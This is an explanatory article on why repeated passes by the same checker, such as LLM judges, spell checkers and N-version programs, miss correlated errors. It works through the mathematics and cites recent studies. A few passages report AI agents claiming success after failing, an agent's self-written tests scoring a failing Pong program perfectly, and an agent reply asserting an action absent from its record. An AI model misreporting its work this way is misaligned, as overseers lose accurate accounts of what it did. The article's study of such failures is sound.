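# Verifier blind spots: why a second pass by the same checker misses the same errors

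## What a checker does and what it can miss

In computing, verification decides whether an output is good enough to use. A generator, which can be a language model, a program or a person, produces the output, and a checker accepts or rejects it. Research papers often call the checker a verifier, or a judge when it is a language model. Most checkers make mistakes, so people run them again, or add a second one much like the first, and keep only what passes every time. How much this helps depends on why the checker failed. Another pass may well catch an error that was missed by chance, but errors in the checker's blind spot get through every time because nothing it examines distinguishes them from correct work.

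A basic spell checker looks up each word of a text in a list, so it misses any error that produces another word on the list. If someone means "a letter from my sister" but types "fomr", the checker underlines it because "fomr" is not on the list. If they type "form" instead, the lookup succeeds and the checker misses the error, however many times it runs. Spelling researchers call this a real-word error. *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) gives an example of the reverse slip, "fill out the from". Golding and Schabes (1996), in *Combining Trigram-based and Feature-based Methods for Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*, cite an analysis in which up to 15% of simple typing slips produced another valid word. They also cite studies of real errors in which the share was anywhere from 25% to over 50%, depending on the application.

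A miss is a wrong output that the checker accepts. A false rejection is a correct output that it rejects. Spell checkers make both mistakes, and the people who build them have to trade one for the other. If a spell checker's word list omits "baht", the currency of Thailand, it falsely rejects the word when someone writes about Thai money, but adding the word makes it miss the error when someone types "baht" for "bath".

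The miss rate, μ, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. A miss rate of 0.3 means that the checker accepts 30% of wrong outputs, not that 30% of accepted outputs are wrong. Some papers write it as β or FPR (false positive rate). Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) call it the "blind-spot rate" in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. This is a looser use of "blind spot", because the rate includes errors that a second pass would catch.

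Repeated checking is now routine in AI. In self-review, a model checks its own work. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), then prompted the same model to look for flaws, and accepted a solution only if it passed all five checks. Other projects use panels of models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) grades short answers by majority vote among three models from three companies. Agent pipelines, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, often check work as they go. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), one agent writes, a second reviews, and a separate program tests whether the formal proof holds.

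Checkers also shape training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges' verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning and as filters on synthetic training data. A common training method samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that the scoring errors within groups of eight had a correlation of 0.53. As far as those errors are concerned, eight scores carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

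### Chance misses and blind spots

Unlike a spell checker, which gives the same verdict every time, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next. Each wrong output therefore has its own per-error miss chance, α, which is the probability that the checker accepts it on a single pass. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, builds a theory of repeated checks on α. The miss rate μ is the average of α over all the errors.

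That average doesn't show whether a second pass will catch the errors the first one missed. For example, two judges could both have μ = 0.3. The first has a 0.3 chance of missing each error on each pass, independently of earlier passes. The second misses the same 30% of errors every time and catches the rest. After one pass over a large test set, both have missed about 30% of the errors. After five passes, the first has let through about 0.24%, while the second has still let through 30%.

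Huang and Yang lean towards thinking that a real checker resembles the first of these. They write that if their verifier overlooks a critical error, a few more runs "would very likely catch it". They base this on long use and give no figures, but it is probably right for many errors.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 olympiad and accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. The team later audited 300 proofs from a development run, adding eight judgments from a third version of the model. One proof got full marks from all 24, although it relied on a symmetry that does not hold and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. If each judgment had independently had an even chance of catching the flaw, all 24 would have missed it about once in 17 million tries. This doesn't prove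 that α, the chance that a single pass misses the error, was exactly 1, since an error with α = 0.9 would survive 24 passes about 8% of the time. The difference hardly matters to anyone relying on those passes, so the blind spot also includes errors with α near 1.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote over enough independent runs can make the error rate arbitrarily low, provided that a single run already distinguishes true items from false ones well enough. A learned judge needs separate evidence that it meets this condition, because it can agree with itself repeatedly and still be wrong. If a single run accepts some error with probability α = 0.6, a majority of three runs accepts it with probability 0.65, so voting makes the result worse.

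### Why a checker has a blind spot

The simplest cause of a missed error is that the evidence never reaches the checker. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles refund requests according to the rules, and the experimenter then plants one fault in a copy of the run, such as a refund paid without the required eligibility check. For four of the six fault types, the customer gets exactly the same reply in both runs, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply has identical input for both. In all 151 such pairs, the judge gave identical verdicts and stated identical reasons.

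This judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of the hidden faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean twins just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When given every step of the run and told to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi used small models on one artificial task, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings. The failure to distinguish hidden faults from their clean twins will, because no judge of any size can tell two identical inputs apart.

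You et al. describe the same gap in agent work generally, where a written record can look complete and still disagree with the files, database or web pages that the agent was supposed to change. Missing evidence also causes false rejections. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges of phone-operating agents sometimes mark a finished task as failed because the change, such as a setting switched internally, never appears on the screen. Evidence can also get lost inside the checker. In a case from *EVIDENT* (2026), the first stage of a judge turned a screenshot into text and left out what a product photo showed, so the later stages could not assess claims about the product that the photo supported.

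A checker can also have the evidence it needs but lack the knowledge or perception to tell right from wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has no reference answer as a second solver, which works out its own answer and accepts the candidate if the two agree. Suppose a question has four options and the judge solves it with probability 0.7. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will accept the generator's wrong answer with probability 0.3/3 = 0.1. If the judge and generator always choose the same wrong option when they err, that probability rises to 0.3. A judge that chooses that option on every pass has a blind spot there. Chen and colleagues restrict the model to single-answer tasks without a rubric or outside evidence. This restriction matters because someone who could never have solved a problem can sometimes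 find an error by checking the units of a result or one step of a proof.

Telling the judge what to look for does not always help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success when they have failed. It measures the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, where guessing would score 0.5. On one benchmark, no combination of five judge models and five prompting conditions scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. On another, GPT-4o, now an old model, reached its best score of 0.537 with a checklist that described a telltale pattern. The judges treated long, busy sequences of actions as a sign of completion, even when none of the actions had changed anything.

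Golding and Schabes tried to repair the spell checker's blind spot by using context, but one of their methods had a blind spot of its own. It tries each candidate word in the sentence and keeps the one that gives the likelier sequence of parts of speech. This works well for "than" and "then", where it was correct 94.9% of the time. But in "a peace of cake", "peace" and "piece" are both nouns, so the sequence is the same and the method can only choose the more common word. It got 42.9% of such cases right, while a method that used the neighbouring words themselves got 89.8%.

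Finally, a capable checker with all the evidence can still miss an error if its instructions don't cover the error. Mohammadi showed the model every step of each run but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. In one type of fault, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. The model flagged this fault in 6 of 50 runs, and in all 50 when it was told to check each step.

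The step-checking instruction also had a gap. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though the record mentioned no subscription. The judge went through all six steps and passed the run. The question may not be the whole cause, since asking about the reply did not reliably fix the problem either. Taking a majority vote of three samples did not help. In 32 of the 42 cases where the vote missed this type of fault, none of the three samples raised a flag.

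*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) gives an example in which no language model did the checking. A program compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit. It computed every figure twice, using two different technologies, and was set to stop if the results differed. The results agreed on all seven figures, but three were wrong. The worst was a count of 932 objects, where a later recount found 220. Both routes relied on the same misreading of the status codes, so their results matched and the check could not catch the error. Another figure was wrong because nobody had fetched one of the source's files, which is another case of missing evidence. This is a single incident, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

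### One hundred errors, checked twice

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the checker misses 30 of the wrong answers on its first pass, a miss rate of 30%. If misses were random and independent from one pass to the next, a second pass would leave 9 errors undetected on average, and a third would leave 2.7.

Now suppose the checker always misses 12 of the 100 errors because they lie in a blind spot, and misses each of the other 88 with probability 18/88, or about 0.2. The first pass still misses 12 + 18 = 30 errors on average. The second pass leaves an average of 12 + 88 × (18/88)², or about 15.7.

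| Passes, all of which must accept | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left with 12 in the blind spot | Share of those in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| 2 | 9 | 15.7 | 77% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 12.8 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 12.0 | almost all |

The number of remaining errors never falls below 12. The checker misses 30% of the errors on the first pass and 52% of the remaining ones on the second. It performs no worse on the second pass, but the errors are harder to catch because the first pass removed mostly the easy ones.

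Extra passes also reject more correct answers. Suppose each pass wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct answers, at random. The second pass then rejects about 43 correct answers to catch 14 wrong ones. The loss can be much larger under a strict rule. In an audit that Moshkov and colleagues deliberately stocked with difficult proofs, their rule requiring 16 approvals out of 16 accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Relaxing the rule to 14 out of 16 cut false rejections to 59.4% but raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%.

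The joint miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that two checks both accept. For any two checks, with miss rates μ₁ and μ₂,

joint miss rate = μ₁ × μ₂ + covariance.

The product of the two miss rates is the share of errors that would survive both checks if their misses were independent. The covariance measures how much the two checks tend to miss the same errors. In the example, 15.7 errors of 100 survive both passes, so 0.157 = 0.09 + 0.067, where the blind spot adds the 0.067. Han shows that when the two checks are passes of the same checker that differ only by chance, the covariance equals the variance of α across the errors. Here that variance is 0.12 × 1² + 0.88 × (18/88)² − 0.3², which is also 0.067.

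A variance cannot be negative, so a second pass of the same checker can at best match independence, and only if every error has the same α. For a spell checker that repeats all its misses, with a miss rate of 0.3, the covariance would be 0.21 and the joint miss rate would also be 0.3. A different check can do better than independence. If it missed a different 30 of the 100 errors, the covariance would be −0.09 and the two checks together would catch every error.

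## What repeating the same check adds

Suppose a right output and a wrong output are identical in everything a checker's verdict depends on. The checker then accepts both with the same probability. If it checks each one k times, any sequence of verdicts, such as accept, accept, reject, is equally likely for both. Any rule based only on these verdicts, such as a majority vote or a unanimity requirement, will therefore accept both outputs equally often.

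When Mohammadi's judge read only the request and the reply, it could not distinguish runs with most of the planted faults from matching runs without them. Over a hundred passes, it would still have flagged both at the same rate.

Even a second run of a deterministic checker, such as a word-list spell checker, adds nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if a checker either always or never accepts a given output, a majority vote over any number of calls has the same error rates as one call. A language model's verdicts can vary between passes, and how much they vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, set it to 1.0 so that repeated checks of a proof would differ. Huang and Yang ran two of their three models at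 0.1, which probably made their five passes more alike.

The argument also applies to outputs that look quite different to the checker. Repeated accept-or-reject verdicts can reveal only the probability that the checker accepts an output, even with unlimited passes. If a judge accepts a certain correct proof and a certain flawed proof 70% of the time each, counting verdicts will never distinguish them, even if the judge rejects them for unrelated reasons. Someone who read those reasons might be able to tell the proofs apart, but that would be a different check.

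Usually the evidence for right and wrong outputs overlaps without being identical. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, give a bound for this case:

false rejection rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

TV, the total variation distance, is the most that the probability of any observable event can differ between right and wrong outputs. It is 0 when the evidence looks the same for both and 1 when it separates them perfectly. For any rule that turns evidence into verdicts, the acceptance rate for right outputs can exceed the rate for wrong ones by at most TV. Rearranging this gives the bound. If TV is 0.2, a checker that falsely rejects only 5% of right outputs must miss at least 75% of wrong ones. The bound is the same for any number of passes, because rereading doesn't change the evidence.

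Guo and colleagues studied agents that rewrite a game-playing program and also write the tests for it. In one experiment, GPT-5.5's own tests gave its Pong program a perfect score of 1.00. In the actual game, the program scored −21.0, slightly worse than random play at −20.7. Rerunning those tests would have produced the same perfect score.

### The Odds Law

Repetition can help when the evidence does distinguish right from wrong and a single pass makes poor use of it. The gain is easiest to follow in odds, the number of right outputs for each wrong one. Let p be the share of outputs that are right and t the share of right outputs that the checker accepts. The accepted outputs then consist of p × t right ones and (1 − p) × μ wrong ones, so

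odds after an accepting pass = odds before × Λ, where Λ = t/μ.

If the next pass has the same Λ among the outputs that got through, it multiplies the odds by Λ again. Each accepting pass therefore adds log Λ to the logarithm of the odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) names this rule and gives an example in which 55% of answers are right and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so Λ is 4. One pass raises the share of right answers among those accepted to 83%, two raise it to 95.1%, and five to 99.92%. Reaching 99.9% by majority vote would take about 1,400 independent answers, each with a 55% chance of being right.

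*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a companion paper, simulates a system that works this way. The system's reliability rises from 55% to 98% with two checks and to 99.9% with four. These figures match the formula, as expected, because the simulated checkers err independently, but they are not evidence about real checkers.

The formula for one pass is Bayes' rule. Reusing Λ for the next pass is correct only if the checker misses the same share of the errors that survived the first pass as it missed of all errors. Aksu states this condition and also proves that checkers reading the same evidence cannot, even combined, do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. He leaves the intermediate case, where passes are partly correlated, as an open problem.

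### Why later passes catch less

Han took up that problem in July 2026. Ignore false rejections for now, and take one wrong output with per-error miss chance α. If the passes are independent for that particular output, it survives k of them with probability αᵏ. Averaging over all wrong outputs gives

share of errors surviving k passes = average of αᵏ.

The Odds Law instead uses μᵏ, the k-th power of the average. Suppose half of a generator's errors have α = 0.1 and the other half have α = 0.5, so that μ = 0.3. After two passes, the average of α² is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, while μ² is 0.09. After five passes, 1.6% of the errors remain, nearly all of them from the harder half. That is more than six times μ⁵, which is 0.24%.

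Repeated checks remove the easy errors first, so the errors that remain are increasingly the ones this checker is most likely to miss. Han proves that whenever α varies, each accepting pass adds less to the log-odds than the one before. The Odds Law is therefore exact for the first pass but overestimates the gain from every later one.

How over-optimistic this is depends on how widely α varies across errors. The natural measure of that variation is the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output, which equals the variance of α divided by μ(1 − μ). The correlation is 0 if every error has the same α, and 1 if the checker always accepts some errors and always rejects the rest. In the earlier example of a hundred errors, with 12 in the blind spot, it is 0.067/0.21, or about 0.32.

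To get exact figures, Han assumes that α follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. The average is then μ = a/(a + b), the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), and

average of αᵏ = a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+k−1)/(a+b+k−1).

Each factor is the miss rate on one pass among the errors that all earlier passes missed. With μ = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.7 and b is about 1.63, so the first five factors are 0.30, 0.51, 0.62, 0.69 and 0.74. Their product is 0.049, so all five passes miss about 5% of errors. The table starts from a pool in which half the answers are right.

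| Passes | Miss rate on the last pass | Errors left of 100 | Right among accepted | Right among accepted if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 15.3 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 9.5 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.9 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8 | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

Someone who measured the first pass and extrapolated by the Odds Law would expect 99.8% of accepted answers to be correct after five passes, but the actual figure would be 95.3%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong would be about twenty times what they expected.

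Under independence, errors decay exponentially, with every pass removing 70% of those that remain. With the Beta curve, the decay eventually becomes polynomial. The surviving share falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, so here the number of passes has to double to remove about two thirds of the remaining errors. Reducing errors to a thousandth of their original number takes 6 passes under independence and about 65 under the Beta curve. The exponent b is larger when nearly undetectable errors (those with α near 1) are rarer, and repetition then works better.

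Han's evidence is synthetic. He simulated verdicts on 4,000 items at a time from distributions like those in the theory and showed that he could recover the correlation from the verdict logs. This tests the estimation method, but not whether α follows anything like a Beta curve for a real judge and generator. The slowdown occurs even without a Beta curve, as long as α varies and passes on a given output are independent.

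The theory also treats the passes as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter and a given output has the same α on every pass. This describes one model rerun with one prompt reasonably well, but not a chain in which the second checker has different instructions or sees different files, because the same error then has a different α at each step.

### The ceiling

Under a Beta curve no error has α exactly equal to 1, so enough passes would catch every error. But if a share w of the errors is in the blind spot, with α = 1, the average of αᵏ can never fall below w, so k passes together can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by at most 1/w. With half the answers right and w = 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to at most 10, so the share of right answers among those accepted can't exceed 10/11, or about 91%. A checker that is better at catching the other 90% of errors approaches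 that limit in fewer passes but doesn't raise it.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, reaches the same kind of limit with a simpler model, which is handy for planning. Let e be the share of all outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors in a blind spot common to all the critics, and s the chance that one critic catches any other error. If the system removes every error that a critic catches, then after m independent critics the share of outputs that are wrong and still undetected is

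e × [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ].

Adding more critics cannot bring this share below e × c, which is 1.2% in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. Gutiérrez concludes that a lower figure requires reducing c with new evidence, tools, human expertise or formal checks.

Errors with α just below 1 are nearly as hard to catch by repetition as errors the checker always accepts. Han compares a simulated checker that always accepts a tenth of the errors with one that accepts the same tenth 97% of the time. Enough passes by the second checker would in theory catch every error, but more than half of that tenth would survive 20 passes, and about 5% would survive 100.

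A majority vote over repeated passes usually catches fewer errors than a rule that every pass must accept. Iyengar shows that, with enough passes, a majority vote accepts every error whose α is above one half. For the Beta curve in the table, that is about 23% of errors, so voting over unlimited passes would only lower the miss rate from 30% to 23%. Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast in preliminary runs on olympiad proofs. Adding passes hardly changed performance under majority voting, but steadily improved it when they rejected a proof if any pass found a flaw.

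There is some evidence of the plateau in real models. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 64 judgments of each candidate proof from the open model gpt-oss-120b. They rejected a proof if enough of its judgments were negative, setting the threshold to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. As they used more judgments per proof, the share of invalid proofs they rejected rose and then levelled off. More judgments gave a better estimate of how often the model rejects each proof, but many invalid proofs had rejection rates no higher than those of some valid ones. On Putnam100, a set based on a university mathematics competition, this method rejected only 38.4% of the invalid proofs.

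The same model did much better when one stage proposed specific errors and another judged whether each was real and serious. It rejected 70.4% at the same 5% limit, although that figure varied considerably between resamplings. The model could therefore catch much of what voting missed, and the plateau came from repeatedly asking it about the whole proof. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, so a stronger judge may well level off higher.

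In *VStress*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the correlation directly by generating five noisy verdicts per item and gradually making their errors share a common cause. As they did so, the gain from taking the majority verdict fell from 11 percentage points to zero, measured in accuracy averaged over right and wrong items. They also report that repeats of one real model shared 78% of their errors, against 32% for models from different families. That comparison deserves less trust because a correlation measure in the same table rises as the overlap falls, which is hard to make sense of.

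### When an extra pass does harm

So far we have assumed that the checker accepts every right answer. In practice, it is more likely to accept some right answers than others, just as it is with errors. For instance, a checker may be more likely to reject valid code written in an unusual style.

Han works out a case in which the checker accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on a single pass. With Beta curves for both groups, reliability peaks at five passes and then declines, whereas the Odds Law predicts that it will climb towards 100%. The numbers below are for a pool of 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

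| Passes | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

An extra pass helps only if the checker accepts the surviving right answers more often than the surviving wrong ones. On the fifth pass it still does, barely, accepting 75.0% of the right answers and 74.2% of the wrong ones. On the sixth it accepts 76.5% and 77.7%, and that pass and every later one make the remaining pool worse. The answers left after many passes are mostly those the checker almost always accepts, which include few right answers and rather more errors. The example is invented, so it shows that this reversal can happen with a checker whose first pass is respectable, but not how common it is.

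Generating answers until one passes doesn't seem to solve the problem, though Han suggests it does because a false rejection then only causes a delay. If each new answer comes from the same mixture of right and wrong, the ratio of right to wrong among those that pass all five checks is still 91 to 25, however many the system generates. In Iyengar's formula for this kind of loop, success likewise levels off with more attempts at the share of right answers among those the checker accepts.

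Repeated checking also makes language models reject more correct answers, though the size of this effect is hard to measure. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, first in the ordinary way and then with a stricter procedure of up to seven checks, which covered the whole proof and then progressively smaller parts. The stricter procedure rejected a proof if any check found a flaw. It caught 81.6% of flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for ordinary checking, but accepted only 85.0% of correct ones, compared with 91.7%.

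They then read 20 of the apparent false rejections by hand. In 10 of them, GPT-5-mini had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, and only 4 were nonsense. For a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. So some of the false rejections attributed to strictness are really labelling errors when the checker is strong, but most are genuine when it is weak.

The same team compared the two methods on the six problems of the 2025 olympiad, using Gemini 3 Pro to write and revise solutions. Repeating the same full check twelve times led to a score of 17 out of 42. Examining individual parts of the solutions led to 22, at about three quarters of the cost. Six problems are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the plateau Nie and colleagues reported.

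### A test that repetition does improve

Some checks follow the Odds Law exactly. The classic example is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It checks a claim that AB = C, where A, B and C are n × n tables of numbers. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead picks a random column r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, or 3 million instead of a billion when n is 1,000.

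The two results always agree when the product is right, so the test never rejects a correct answer, but they can also agree by chance when the product is wrong. Suppose the true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), and C has a 9 in place of the 8. With r = (1, 0), the test uses only the first column, which is correct, and accepts. With r = (0, 1), it compares 8 with 9 and rejects. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

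The test misses any wrong product with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, which has at least one nonzero entry, d. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row. Suppose every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies d. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 changes the total for d's row by d, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero. The test picks each value with probability 1/2, which gives the bound. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) gives another short proof of the same bound.

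If each run uses a fresh r, the probability that all k runs miss a given wrong product is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty runs bring that below one in a million and, at n = 1,000, take far less computation than redoing the multiplication. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for checking language-model computations that a user has handed to another machine, describes a version that draws the entries of r from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The probability that one run misses is then at most one over the number of elements, so a single run is usually enough with a billion elements.

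A language-model judge also draws fresh randomness on each pass, and in Han's theory its passes on a given output are independent, just as Freivalds' are. The two differ in how often a pass can miss a particular error. Freivalds' proof covers every wrong C, so α is at most 1/2 for each one, and the average of αᵏ cannot exceed 2⁻ᵏ. A judge with μ = 0.3 does better than 1/2 on average, but its α can still be 0.99 for some errors. After five passes, the judge in the Beta example misses 4.9% of errors, while Freivalds' test misses at most 3.1%, even though the test's guarantee for a single pass is much weaker.

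The vector r has to be chosen at random after C is settled. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) contrasts the test with the older Huang–Abraham scheme, which checks a product against fixed checksums of its rows and columns. Infinitely many errors leave those checksums unchanged. For example, if a fault adds 1 to the top left and bottom right entries of a 2 × 2 product and subtracts 1 from the other two, every row and column total stays the same. The checksum method misses that fault on every run, while Freivalds' test catches it half the time. If whoever produced C knew r in advance, they could build a wrong answer that passes for that r, and repeating the test with the same r would miss the error again.

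Even with fresh randomness, Freivalds' test checks only whether C equals AB. If a program correctly multiplies the wrong two matrices, the test will accept the result every time.

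## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

When repeated passes by one checker miss the same errors, an obvious remedy is to use a checker built by someone else. Software engineers have tried this since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system takes the answer that most of them give. Each version therefore checks the others, and an error gets past the vote only when a majority of versions fail on the same input.

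A system with only two versions can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, but it can treat the disagreement as an alarm. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed.

If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, both fail on one input in a million. Testing could hardly establish so low a rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, note that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 test runs without a failure. For one in a million, it would take 4.6 million. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates requires far less testing, but it assumes independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility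 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

### Twenty-seven programmers, one million inputs

At ordinary failure rates, researchers can test independence directly. Knight and Leveson reported the best-known attempt in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

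Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the faults the versions shared. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together on less than one input, but they did so on 704, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected by chance. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis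 appeared in programs from both universities, so having been taught at the same university doesn't explain them.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons of limited precision, so they gave different results in borderline cases. Other programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking the angle they form, but handled only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

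Knight and Leveson suspected that the programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They thought that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. The experiment does have limits, since students wrote the programs, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and there was only one task. But one counterexample is enough to show that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

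### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why this should happen. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen one fails on input x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two teams that work separately amount to two independent draws from this population, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

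chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the failure rates leaves out the second term, the variance in difficulty across inputs. This variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. In any real task some inputs are harder than others, so separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

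Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs.

| Input | How often it occurs | One version fails (θ) | Both fail (θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Weighted average | | 0.58% | 0.37% |

If the two versions failed independently, the chance that both fail would be 0.0034%. The true figure is 110 times higher. When one version fails, the other fails with probability 0.64, because the input is probably a hard one. Both versions still fail together less often than a single version fails, but a majority vote among three versions would fail on 0.63% of inputs, which is worse than using one version. Most programs are wrong on input types 3 and 4, so voting makes a wrong answer on them more likely. As more versions are added, the failure rate would rise towards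 0.85%, the combined share of those two input types.

Han's result for two passes of one checker has the same form, with α, the chance of missing a given error, in place of θ. Reliability researchers had applied the argument to checking long before Han. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) shows that the effects of repeatedly applying one fault-finding procedure are not independent, and that assuming independence always gives an overly optimistic result.

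### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when both versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each team work by a different method, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. With difficulties θ_A and θ_B,

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

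This is the same formula as for the joint miss rate, but here the covariance can be negative. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 inputs are hard for method A, and that half of all programs written by that method fail on each of them. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two programs written by method A both fail on 0.25%. If method B also has ten hard inputs, all different from A's, a program written by method A and one written by method B never fail together, which is better than the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent.

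The benefit shrinks quickly if the hard inputs overlap. With five of the ten in common, both versions fail on 0.125% of inputs, still fifty times the rate expected if they failed independently. Using different languages or tools therefore helps only to the extent that it changes which inputs the teams get wrong. Later testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines.

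### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, which kept N-version programming to a few safety-critical fields. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software with tools, have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave coding agents Knight and Leveson's original specification (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They combined five agent systems, 23 models from several vendors, and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations, and gave each configuration one attempt. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

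On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio for the human programs was about ten, but the agents' lower ratio understates how correlated their failures were. About 85 of the 115 expected coincidences involve the worst version, which failed so often that many of its failures would coincide with others by chance. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

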